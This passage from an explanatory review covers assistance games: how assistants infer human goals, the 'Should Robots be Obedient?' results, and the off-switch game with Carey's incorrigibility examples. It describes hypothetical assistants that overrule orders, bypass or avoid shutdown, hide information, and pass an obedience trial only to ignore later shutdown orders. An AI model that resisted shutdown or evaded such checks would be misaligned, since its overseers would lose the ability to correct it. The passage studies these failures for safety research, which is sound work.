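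Like the human in the paperclip game, the teacher knows how the assistant will interpret her, because her rule uses φ_θ. Real people might misjudge how the assistant will interpret them.

### Baselines, seeds and reporting

A comparison needs a baseline tuned as carefully as the new method. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show that a standard learning algorithm did badly in a lunar-landing game with settings borrowed from another task, but much better after retuning. On the grid, the follow-up varied β only for the teacher. A fairer comparison would search for the best β for each human, trying the same number of values for both. It would then test the chosen settings on new values of θ, because the best score in any search is partly luck.

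Three other baselines would help with the grid. One is the expert who gives several short demonstrations with the same total number of steps. Another is an assistant that learns nothing. Its weights would average zero, so it would have no reason to prefer any square, and its regret would show how much there was to gain from learning. The third is a human who moves at random, to test whether any wandering path teaches as well as a deliberate one.

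The human who teaches and the human who only demonstrates should be simulated with the same random seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows how much this helps. If the results of both conditions have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the estimated difference has variance 2σ²/n for n separate runs per condition and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for n pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, one pair is as informative as ten separate runs of each condition. With a negative correlation, pairing makes the estimate less precise. In Sharma's simulated economy, adding a universal basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. With 22 pairs, the 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. An analysis that ignored the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018, which is too wide to show whether inequality rose or fell.

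Reusing a seed doesn't always produce a matched pair. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and a simulated human who makes noisy choices uses more of them than one who doesn't. If a single sequence controls everything, the assistant may start its half on different squares in the two conditions. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate sequences for the environment and the agent, so that the environment stays the same.

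The number of runs should depend on how the results vary. Patterson and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs. Ten runs would include no such failure 60% of the time, and the average would then look both too high and too certain. They consider five runs too few in almost all cases, and even thirty can be too few. They also distinguish a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks with more runs, from a tolerance interval, which covers, say, 90% of individual agents. The tolerance interval is more useful to a person with an unusual θ.

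Testing another thousand values of θ on a solvable grid takes little effort, but it covers only one kind of world. The 2016 experiment varied only the number of features. The two-hill example suggests that the distance between hills and the length of each phase matter too. If the assistant has 30 steps instead of ten, walking from B to A earns 26 and staying earns 24, so the expert's misleading demonstration does no harm. A researcher could learn more from 50 values of θ on each of 20 different maps than from 1,000 on one.

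The report should give the difference in total reward with an interval around it, the share of cases in which teaching did worse, and the results for each map. It should also justify the number of runs. For example, if the advantage of teaching has a standard deviation of 2 across values of θ, 400 pairs of runs give a standard error of 0.1. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* reviewed 321 articles, of which 100 reported a simulation. Many of those 100 didn't justify the number of repetitions or share their code and data.

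### A belief that the human cannot change

Teaching worked on the grid even though the assistant took it for an ordinary demonstration. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that teaching such an assistant can also be useless. Lazarski had already proved in a thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (April 2026), that there is a limit to what this assistant can learn, however rational the human is.

In the game, two blocks are already in place. The human adds a third, and the assistant adds a fourth. Each new block goes either at the side or on top. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

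Let b be the assistant's initial belief in A. A perfectly rational literal human always chooses the side if she wants A and, as before, half the time if she wants B. After seeing a block at the side, a literal assistant (one that expects such a human) therefore updates its belief to

b_new = b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest belief in A that any single human move can produce. The other move, a block on top, reduces belief in A to zero. If b is 0.2, the maximum is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33.

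More generally, the belief has a ceiling whenever two goals share a best move. If A has k equally good moves and B has m, a shared move can raise the belief in A from b to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). This formula is already for a perfectly rational human, so making her more reliable can't raise the ceiling.

After the human places a block at the side, the assistant expects 2b_new from placing its own block at the side and 2(1 − b_new) from placing it on top. It therefore builds A only if b_new is above ½, which requires b to be above 1/3. When b is below 1/3, the assistant always completes B. A human who wants A can then at best place her own block correctly before the assistant misplaces the next one, for a total of 0 instead of 2.

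Because b is also the proportion of humans who want A, the average loss is 2b when b is below 1/3. With b = 0.2, the pair earns 1.6 out of 2 on average, and all of the loss falls on the fifth of people who want A. When b is above 1/3, the assistant takes every block at the side as a request for A, so it misreads the half of B-seekers who happened to start there, and the average loss is 1 − b. The loss is greatest at b = 1/3, where the pair loses a third of the available reward.

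The effect of teaching depends on whether the assistant starts above or below 1/3. If it starts above, the human can remove the loss on her own by always choosing the top when she wants B, because the literal assistant already responds correctly to both moves. If it starts below, nothing she does makes any difference, so the assistant has to interpret her differently.

### Interpreting the move as a lesson

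A pragmatic assistant assumes that the human is teaching a literal assistant that sometimes slips. Suppose b = 0.2 and this imagined assistant has a rationality parameter of 1. After a block at the side, its belief in A is 1/3, so it expects 0.67 from the side and 1.33 from the top, and chooses the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, it is sure of B but still makes the wrong choice 12% of the time. The human's expected rewards are:

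| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A literal human who wanted B had no preference, but this one gains 0.44 by choosing the top. A perfectly rational teacher therefore always chooses the side for A and the top for B, so a pragmatic assistant needs only one block, as long as it initially gave both shapes a nonzero probability.

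The result requires each goal to have a best teaching move that it shares with no other goal, so the human needs at least as many moves as there are goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add a second condition, that the teaching move loses no reward compared with how the pair would play if the assistant already knew the goal. If both conditions hold, the two players earn as much as a fully informed pair. No pair can earn more, so their policies are optimal.

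The block game meets both conditions. The navigation game meets neither, because a human with five actions can't give infinitely many values of θ a separate first move, and visiting the lesser hill reduces her reward. A teacher in that game needs a longer path to convey θ and has to weigh what the path teaches against the reward she loses by taking it. The theorem doesn't cover games where one move signals several goals, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave those games to future work.

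### What the curves check

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validate the theorem by calculating the assistant's belief for humans who are not perfectly rational. With b = 0.2 and the imagined assistant's rationality parameter still at 1, their formulas give these beliefs in A after a block at the side:

| Human's β | Pragmatic assistant's belief in A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
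| 10 | 0.95 |

The assistant starts to build A when the human's β reaches about 2.7. At β = 1, the assistant's belief is slightly below the literal ceiling of 0.33, so pragmatic interpretation helps little when the human is very noisy.

These figures depend heavily on how reliable the imagined assistant is. If its rationality parameter is 10 instead of 1, it will almost never build A by accident, and the human gains only about 0.0025 from choosing the informative move. Her β then has to be about 550, rather than 2.7, before the pragmatic assistant builds A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive this exponential growth in the required β and map the belief over both parameters for b = 0.01, but most of their curves set the assistant's rationality parameter to 1.

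In this validation, the researchers put values of β into the formulas and plot the results. No simulated or real person places a block, so there is no sampling error and no need for seeds or significance tests. The check can catch mistakes in the algebra, because the curves should approach the limits in the theorem. It also shows how quickly they do so, which can't be read from the limits alone. Only an error in the derivation or the code could have made the check fail.

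Simulating humans with the same formulas the proof uses would make the test circular. A more informative experiment would use simulated humans who choose by some other rule, because the proof assumes its model of the human.

Another experiment would measure how often the theorem applies. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an algorithm that checks both conditions in time that grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves open to each player. A researcher could generate many small games, count how many meet both conditions, and measure how much reward pragmatic interpretation adds in the rest.

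## Dropping the theorem's assumptions one at a time

Researchers can test what happens when one of a theorem's assumptions fails by violating it by controlled amounts while keeping the world and random seeds fixed. They can then plot a property of the assistant, such as its reward or how often it obeys, against the size of the violation. The plot should include the case with no violation, where researchers can check the code against the theorem's known answer.

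### An overconfident assistant

The easiest assumption to drop is that the assistant has the right value for the human's rationality parameter, β. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and a step towards her goal is worth 1 to her while a step towards the other is worth 0. Her β is 1, so she steps towards her goal 73% of the time. The assistant assumes that β is 5, which would mean she does so 99.3% of the time. If her first step is a mistake, the assistant becomes 99.3% confident in the wrong goal, when the correct β would make it only 73% confident.

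The harm depends on what the assistant can do with this belief. Say it has to decide after one step whether to fetch something for her. The right item earns 1, the wrong one loses 5, and doing nothing earns 0, so fetching is worthwhile only if the assistant is more than 83% sure. An assistant with the correct β does nothing. The overconfident one always fetches, expecting to earn 0.96, but earns 0.73 − 5 × 0.27 ≈ −0.61 on average.

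This reward is 0 for any assumed β up to 1.61 and −0.61 above that, so someone who tested only an assumed β of 1.5 would conclude that overestimating β is harmless. Underestimating β can also reduce the reward. If the human's β is 5 and the assistant assumes 1, it does nothing and misses the 0.96 it could have earned.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied such errors more generally and proved that a small bias in behaviour, if an adversary chooses it, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. This bound is a reason to build better models of humans, but it doesn't rule out sudden drops like the one above, because a slightly different belief can still change the assistant's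 action.

Some errors come from assuming the wrong kind of human model rather than the wrong parameter value. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the right type of irrationality with inference that always assumes a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one gridworld example, a short-sighted human walks to a reward at the bottom of the board because she can't see the one at the top. An assistant that assumes she can see both concludes that the top reward isn't much better.

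An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who had no way to judge a cheaper product on its merits and bought the one in flashy packaging. An assistant that doesn't realise she lacked that option infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the assistant mistakes the best feedback she could have given for the worst and infers the opposite of what she wants.

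### When it pays to disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, carried out the most complete test of this type. In each round of their game, the human orders the assistant to take an action, and the assistant either follows the order or does something else. As in the navigation experiment, θ is a set of weights on features, here the features of each action. The available actions change from round to round, but θ stays the same, so the assistant can learn from past orders. Two quantities describe the result:

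- Obedience is the probability that the assistant follows the order.
- The autonomy advantage is the expected reward of what the assistant does, minus the expected reward of what the human ordered.

A blindly obedient assistant has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. Any assistant with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

Suppose a person always prefers tea or always prefers coffee, with equal probability, and each morning she orders the drink she prefers 73% of the time. The assistant brings whichever drink she has ordered more often, and follows the latest order if there is a tie. It therefore obeys every order on the first two mornings. On the third, it brings the right drink 82% of the time, so its autonomy advantage is 0.09, and it obeys 80% of the time. After many mornings it always brings the right drink. Its advantage is then 0.27, and it obeys 73% of the time,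 because that is how often she orders the drink she prefers.

Milli and colleagues proved that the optimal assistant, which acts on the average θ under its belief, does not have a negative autonomy advantage in any round. This holds because obeying is always one of its options, and it picks the option with the highest expected reward. The guarantee applies to the average, so the assistant will sometimes overrule an order that was right.

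They also proved that the optimal assistant is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, every θ that fits her orders makes the latest one the best action, so the assistant has no reason to disobey. If she does make mistakes, the assistant eventually learns θ well enough to spot them.

The simulations used 10 actions and 10 features, with θ and the features drawn from normal distributions. The human's temperature was 2 (β = 0.5 in the convention used here), so by a rough calculation she orders the best action about half the time. Averaging over all possible θ is slow, so the assistant acted on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single θ that made her orders most likely. It earned more than a blindly obedient assistant, and its advantage rose towards the maximum while its obedience fell. With a less rational human, the advantage ended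 up higher but took longer to get there, because her orders were less reliable evidence of what she wanted.

### The wrong rationality and the wrong features

All these results assume that the assistant has the right model. Milli and colleagues first gave it the wrong β and proved that this doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood assistant does. The probability of an order depends only on the product of β and θ, so if the assistant assumes a β that is ten times too high, it infers a θ that is ten times too small. Its estimate of every action's value is then also ten times too small, so it still chooses the same action.

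The optimal assistant lacks this protection because it weighs the orders against its initial belief, so overestimating the human makes it too obedient. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the person prefers tea, and she orders coffee. With the correct β of 1, its confidence in tea falls to 77% and it brings tea anyway. If it assumes that β is 5, its confidence in tea falls to 6% and it brings coffee, which will be the wrong drink 77% of the time.

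Milli and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be better not to use the optimal policy. But their definition of a robust assistant requires only that it act the same under the wrong β as under the right one. In the fetching example, the maximum-likelihood assistant treats the likelier goal as certain, so it fetches after one step whatever β it assumes. It is perfectly robust by their definition, but it loses 0.61 on average even when its β is correct.

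The next experiment changed the number of features the maximum-likelihood assistant considered. With extra features that had no effect on the true reward, the assistant was more obedient than with the correct set, but its advantage stayed positive and still approached the maximum. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning that blind obedience would have been better.

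An assistant disobeys more when its model leaves out features the human cares about, because sensible orders then look like mistakes. Suppose an assistant ranks ten restaurants by price alone, and the human asks for the fourth cheapest because she likes the food. Someone who cares only about price would want either the cheapest or the most expensive, so no value of θ can explain her request and the assistant overrules it. Adding features to the model increases the number of orders that some value of θ can explain.

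In the simulated game, an assistant with an incomplete list of features eventually picks the action that is best on the listed features and random on the others. I estimate that the list must include four or five of the ten features before this beats obeying a human with β = 0.5. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports that an assistant with an incomplete model of preferences keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely, so more data will not fix the problem.

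### Detecting a missing feature

Because missing features are so much worse than surplus ones, Milli and colleagues designed a test for missing features. It relies on another of their theorems, which shows that the maximum-likelihood assistant will follow its first order if any θ makes that order the best action. If the list of features is adequate, such a θ should almost always exist.

The assistant therefore starts with a trial period of ten rounds in which it obeys every order. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order were the only one it had ever received. If it would have disobeyed more than a small fraction of them, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this assistant did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

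The test can't catch every missing feature. With ten random actions and nine features, there is always some θ that makes any given action the best, so an assistant that lacks one feature out of ten will pass every time. This does little harm, since nine features are plenty. Ten orders are also a small sample. If the assistant would disobey one isolated order in twenty, there is a 60% chance that the trial period will include no such order.

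### A reward that leaves something out

A person who writes the reward herself may also leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a gridworld called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and she writes a reward that works well there. The test map is 5% lava, which she never thought about.

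A robot that takes the designer's written reward literally may drive through the lava. The proposed robot instead treats that reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour on the training map, and a parameter β represents how good she is at choosing such rewards. Since the training map has no lava, any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so seeing the written reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

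A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose it thinks a lava cell could be worth anything from −1 to 1, with an average of 0, and a shortcut over three lava cells would save it 1 point. A robot that acts on the average θ takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw several possible rewards from its belief and choose the path that does best in the worst case. The worst case for the shortcut is about 1 − 3 = −2, so the robot goes round. Acting on the average is optimal if the robot's initial belief is right. The cautious rule gives up some expected reward to guard against that belief being wrong.

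The cautious robot touched lava much less often than the others. In the simplest version, though, the robot had a sensor for lava, so its list of features was complete even though the designer's reward was not. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers describing each cell, with a different typical pattern for each terrain. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava if the designer based her reward directly on those numbers. When she first used a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the robots did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

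Since every new thing in Lavaland was dangerous, a robot that avoided anything unfamiliar would also have scored well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold too. A fairer test would add new terrain that is harmless or valuable and measure what the robot loses by avoiding it. The researchers also chose their version of the worst-case rule after comparing several on two of the tasks in the final experiment, so its results on those two may be somewhat inflated.

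The method's caution helps only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the rewards the robot considers possible. If the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the designer wants.

### An assistant that sees more than the human

Emmons and colleagues drop the assumption that both players see the whole state of the world. In their product game, hiding products helped only when the assistant had private information about them. Another of their examples shows why. An assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and can choose whether to record the outcome. The installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a record, she should never run the experiment, so the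 pair earns 0. If the outcome is recorded, she runs it only after a successful installation, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The assistant can't see the outcome without the record either, so it has nothing private to convey and no reason to hide a failed installation.

Even without private information, an assistant may have a reason to withhold facts from a human who makes mistakes. In a third example, a Boltzmann-rational human has to choose one of two settings for a command. The wrong setting earns 0, and the right one earns either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual tells her which is right and how much it is worth. A short summary tells her only which is right, so she values it at 4, the average. Her expected reward depends on β as follows:

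| β | Full manual | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 1.3 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Emmons and colleagues report that the summary is better at β = 1, but the other rows show that this depends on β. A very unreliable human does better with the manual, because knowing that 7 points are at stake makes her more careful. The summary becomes better at a β of about 0.78, where she already gets most of the important decisions right and benefits from treating the minor ones as equally important. Its advantage never exceeds 0.09 and has almost disappeared by β = 5.

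The researchers explain the example by saying a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The benefit comes entirely from the Boltzmann formula, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, so it would be risky to conclude from this that real people need shorter manuals.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the user wants. Suppose she cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics or for general use, and only slightly about the brand of its processor. If both machines on offer are for general use, the assistant learns only which brand she prefers from her choice. If it disguises one as a graphics machine, it learns which type she prefers and can use this later. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the human and the assistant can send each other messages freely, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference,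 even when the human takes what she sees at face value and doesn't use her choices as signals.

A researcher who drops the assumption of full observation can't count every fact the assistant hides as misconduct, because some hiding may serve the human. In a world small enough to solve, the researcher can work out how much the optimal assistant would hide and count only hiding beyond that as a fault.

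### A goal that changes

The original game also fixes θ for the whole episode, while *ColorGrid* (2025) lets it change. The board has 32 by 32 cells, and a tenth of them contain a block in one of three colours. A simulated human, the leader, knows which colour is currently the goal, and the assistant has to work it out by watching. Either player can collect blocks. At each step, the goal has about a 2% chance of changing to another colour.

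An assistant that assumes a fixed goal becomes overconfident as its evidence ages. Suppose it is 95% sure of the goal and then sees nothing informative for 32 steps. At this rate of change, its confidence should fall to 56%, but it stays at 95%. Bayes' rule can handle a changing goal with one extra operation, which moves a little probability from each colour to the other two at every step.

The trained assistants did badly, more because of the size of the rewards than because the goal changed. In the main experiment, a wrong block always lost 1 point, while the reward for a right one varied. When a right block earned 4 points, a random block gained points on average, and the assistant learned to collect everything. When a right block earned 1, a random block lost a third of a point on average, and the assistant learned to collect nothing. The assistant learned to prefer the right colour only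 when a right block earned 2, which made a random block worth 0 on average, and even then it made mistakes. A simple program that went for whatever colour the leader had last collected did much better than all three. The trained assistants' results come from a single random seed.

The researchers then raised the probability that the goal changes at each step from 0 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the reward hardly differed. An assistant that can't learn a fixed goal has little reward to lose when the goal starts to change, so this result doesn't show that assistants cope well with changing goals. The probabilities were also too far apart to cover the interesting range, which lies between 0 and 0.25. At 0.25, a goal lasts four steps on average, while the nearest block of the right colour is typically about three steps away, so the leader's choices are out of date almost as soon as the assistant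 sees them.

Repeating the sweep with the simple copying program, or with an assistant that uses Bayes' rule, would be more informative, because both work when the goal is fixed. The training method can matter more than the assumption under test. In another experiment, where both players knew the goal colour, gradually introducing the penalty for wrong blocks raised the pair's reward from −0.7 to 48.8.

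### Refusing dangerous orders

In Milli and colleagues' model, the human gives bad orders by accident, and the worst that can happen is a low reward. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a newer benchmark in which some orders are dangerous. A simulated robot receives a noisy estimate of each order's risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky orders. Refusing whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold reduced this to 25.8%.

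The researchers also trained robots with four reinforcement learning methods and tested them first with the types of user they had trained with, then with unfamiliar users under altered conditions. The averages for the four methods fell in these ranges:

| | Familiar users | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Risky orders that led to harm | 1.3–1.9% | 8.3–11.4% |
| Refusals per episode | 14.2–16.9 | 25.5–31.2 |
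| Simulated trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.46–0.58 |

Under stress, the robots refused far more often and still caused more harm, which shows how trained disobedience can fail. But the benchmark doesn't test the theorems about obedience, because the robots weren't value learners. They followed a reward that the designers built from task progress, safety, trust and other terms, and they never tried to infer what the user wanted.

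The trust figures come from a formula that Kuzmenko and Shvai based on a survey of 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, who read short scenarios and rated how the robot responded. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust at 2.84 for a robot that complied and more than 6 for robots that refused with an explanation. Every scenario involved a clearly risky request, so the survey didn't test how people react when a robot refuses a sensible one.

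The stress tests also make it hard to tell why harm increased. They combined three new types of user with changes to the noise in the risk estimate, the chance that a risky order does harm, and the user's influence on the robot's threshold for refusing. The published figures average over all of these. The same decisions would cause more harm if risky orders were more likely to do harm, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with the robot's judgement. Separate results for each change would show whether this is the case.

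Testing combinations is still worthwhile, because two errors that are harmless separately can cause harm together. In the fetching example, an assistant that assumes β = 1.5 instead of 1 correctly does nothing. So does one that has the right β but thinks a wrong item loses 4 points instead of 5. An assistant that makes both mistakes fetches every time and loses 0.61 points on average.

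## Testing whether the agent lets itself be switched off

In Milli and colleagues' game, the human could order any action, and a good assistant sometimes overruled her. Overruling an order to shut down is more serious, because a person who can't switch off a faulty assistant may have no other way to correct it. An assistant is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting.

Most goals give a machine a reason to resist being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, will fail if someone switches it off first. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an assistant that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to leave its off switch working.

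### The game and a two-line proof

The game lasts one round. The assistant is considering an action worth U to both players. The human knows U, but the assistant knows only how likely each value is. It has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the off switch. The pair earns U.
- Switch itself off. The pair earns 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human either allows it, which earns U, or switches the assistant off, which earns 0.

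If the human is rational, waiting is always at least as good as the other two options:

1. She allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting earns max(U, 0), which is never less than U or 0.
2. Averaging over the assistant's belief gives E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), and the right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options.

Waiting is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

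The proof works only if the human's decision depends on U. If lightning might strike the assistant while it waits, the expected value of waiting is only a fraction of E[U], which is never higher than the value of the better option, acting or switching off. The interruption in *AI Safety Gridworlds* was also random, so under the theorem a value learner would have no reason to accept it.

### The curve a simulation should reproduce

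Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting earns 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the assistant waits for a rational human to decide, she allows the action only when it is good, and the pair earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Waiting then earns 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e:

| Human's error rate e | Waiting earns | Acting earns | Best choice |
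|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

A correct simulation should show the assistant waiting at every e below 0.4 and acting at every e above it. As e increases, the average reward should fall in a straight line from 6 to 2 and then stay at 2. The case e = 0.5 is a useful control because the human's choice is then a coin toss. An assistant that still waits there must be doing so for some reason other than the information in her choice.

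An agent that learns by trial and error will probably change its behavior gradually around e = 0.4 rather than sharply. If it tries each option in separate games, it needs about 57 games per option at e = 0.1 before the difference in average reward is twice its standard error, and about 14,000 at e = 0.38. A trained agent that acts at e = 0.38 is therefore weak evidence of a bug, while one that acts at e = 0.1 has a serious fault.

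The threshold also depends on how confident the assistant is. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, acting earns 20p − 10 and waiting earns 10p − 10e. Waiting is best when p lies between e and 1 − e. An assistant that is 60% sure will wait at error rates up to 0.4, but one that is 95% sure will wait only at rates up to 0.05. If it is certain, it won't wait for a human who can make any mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves for several models of human error that an assistant will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The example shows that uncertainty is not always enough, since an assistant that is 95% sure won't wait for a human who errs one time in ten.

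Sometimes an agent is right not to wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

### What else moves the threshold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, rather than at a fixed rate. If the bad outcome is worth −1 instead of −10, the value of acting rises to 5.6. A human with β = 1 then makes the wrong choice in about 11% of games, nearly always by allowing the slightly harmful action. Waiting for her earns 5.89, so the assistant should wait. If she made equally many mistakes but was just as likely to misjudge a good action as a bad one, waiting would earn 5.31 and the assistant should act. A simulation that reports only the overall error rate therefore omits how the errors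 are distributed, which can reverse the result.

The incentive to wait can also be positive but tiny. Suppose the assistant's belief about U is normally distributed with mean 2, and the human is rational. The gain from waiting is 3.07 if the standard deviation is 10, 0.17 if it is 2, and 0.008 if it is 1. The game assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the pair's shared payoff. If asking reduced it by even 0.01, the assistant with a standard deviation of 1 would bypass the switch.

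A designer might respond by making the assistant less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but this can reduce the reward. Suppose nine out of ten proposed actions are good and the human errs with probability 0.2. Acting earns 8 points per game on average, and waiting earns 7. An assistant that wrongly believes only 60% of the actions are good will wait, losing an average of 1 point per game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that reward is highest when the assistant's uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty loses more reward when the assistant has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff: too much certainty weakens the incentive to wait for an irrational human, and too much uncertainty makes the assistant too inefficient to be useful.

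Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the assistant can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what the action is worth, and decide for itself. In the example with values of ±10, a reliable source would let it earn 6 whatever the human's error rate. This is more than it earns by waiting whenever e is above zero, so in a simulation with such a source, the assistant should no longer wait over any range of error rates.

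### When the assistant's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the assistant's belief is correct. Suppose 60% of actions are good and the human errs one time in ten, but the assistant believes that 95% are good. It acts and earns 2 on average, when it could have earned 5 by waiting. A simulation that draws U from the assistant's own prior will never reveal this problem.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a more damaging example. An assistant can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky route is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the assistant which route to take. Nine assistants in ten have the correct formula, but the tenth has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ.

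The faulty assistant still learns about θ from the human's orders, but this doesn't help. By its formula the risky route is worth 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so no order can persuade it to take the safe route. Even if the human always gives the right order, the average reward is negative:

- Working assistants earn 2 or 1, which contributes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.
- Faulty assistants earn 2 when θ is 0, which contributes 0.05 × 2 = 0.10.
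- Faulty assistants lose 50 when θ is 1, which contributes −2.50.

The total is −1.05. Adding an off switch partway along the risky route changes nothing, because the faulty assistant values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54.

Carey then tried several repairs. If the programmer hard-codes the assistant to obey the shutdown order, a human who always asks for the safe route and shuts down any assistant that disobeys earns 0.9 on average. But if the assistant can avoid the place where the order can reach it, the faulty assistant does so, and the average reward becomes negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes working assistants shut down too, so the pair earns nothing.

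A subtler repair, called utility indifference, gives the assistant as much utility for shutting down as it expected from continuing. In the simple version that Carey examined, the faulty assistant still bypasses the switch if doing so slightly raises its utility, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, but not if doing so slightly lowers it.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because the faulty assistant's belief is wrong and more observations won't correct it. But it limits the theorem's practical value, since people want an off switch mainly for machines with undiscovered faults. Carey also describes a fault that Milli and colleagues' trial period would miss. Suppose an assistant can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial, then carries out the bad action every time afterwards. If the good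 action were shutting down, the assistant would ignore every shutdown order while passing its own check.

Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, and that the assistant should have no incentive to remove or avoid that module, even if much of the assistant's other code is wrong. A simulation can test for this by adding random errors to the prior, the reward formula and the list of actions, then counting how many of the resulting assistants still shut down. Carey worked out his examples by hand and chose errors that cause trouble, so the examples don't show how often a typical error would cause trouble.

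### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human, a shared reward and a correct prior.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy kind, made for version 1.0, or the modern kind, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

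| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she lets it run. Across the two versions, the pair earns 1 on average.

The human and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits for the human only when the code is modern. Legacy code earns +3 or −1. The human allows modern code only on version 2.0, where it earns +5, and blocking it earns 0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant should therefore act without waiting for the human half of the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

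Communication removes the conflict in this example. If the assistant always waits but can tell her which type of code it has, she can make the best decision in every case, and the pair earns 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always wait and still be optimal if the human already knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. By contrast, an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait.

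Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In another version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
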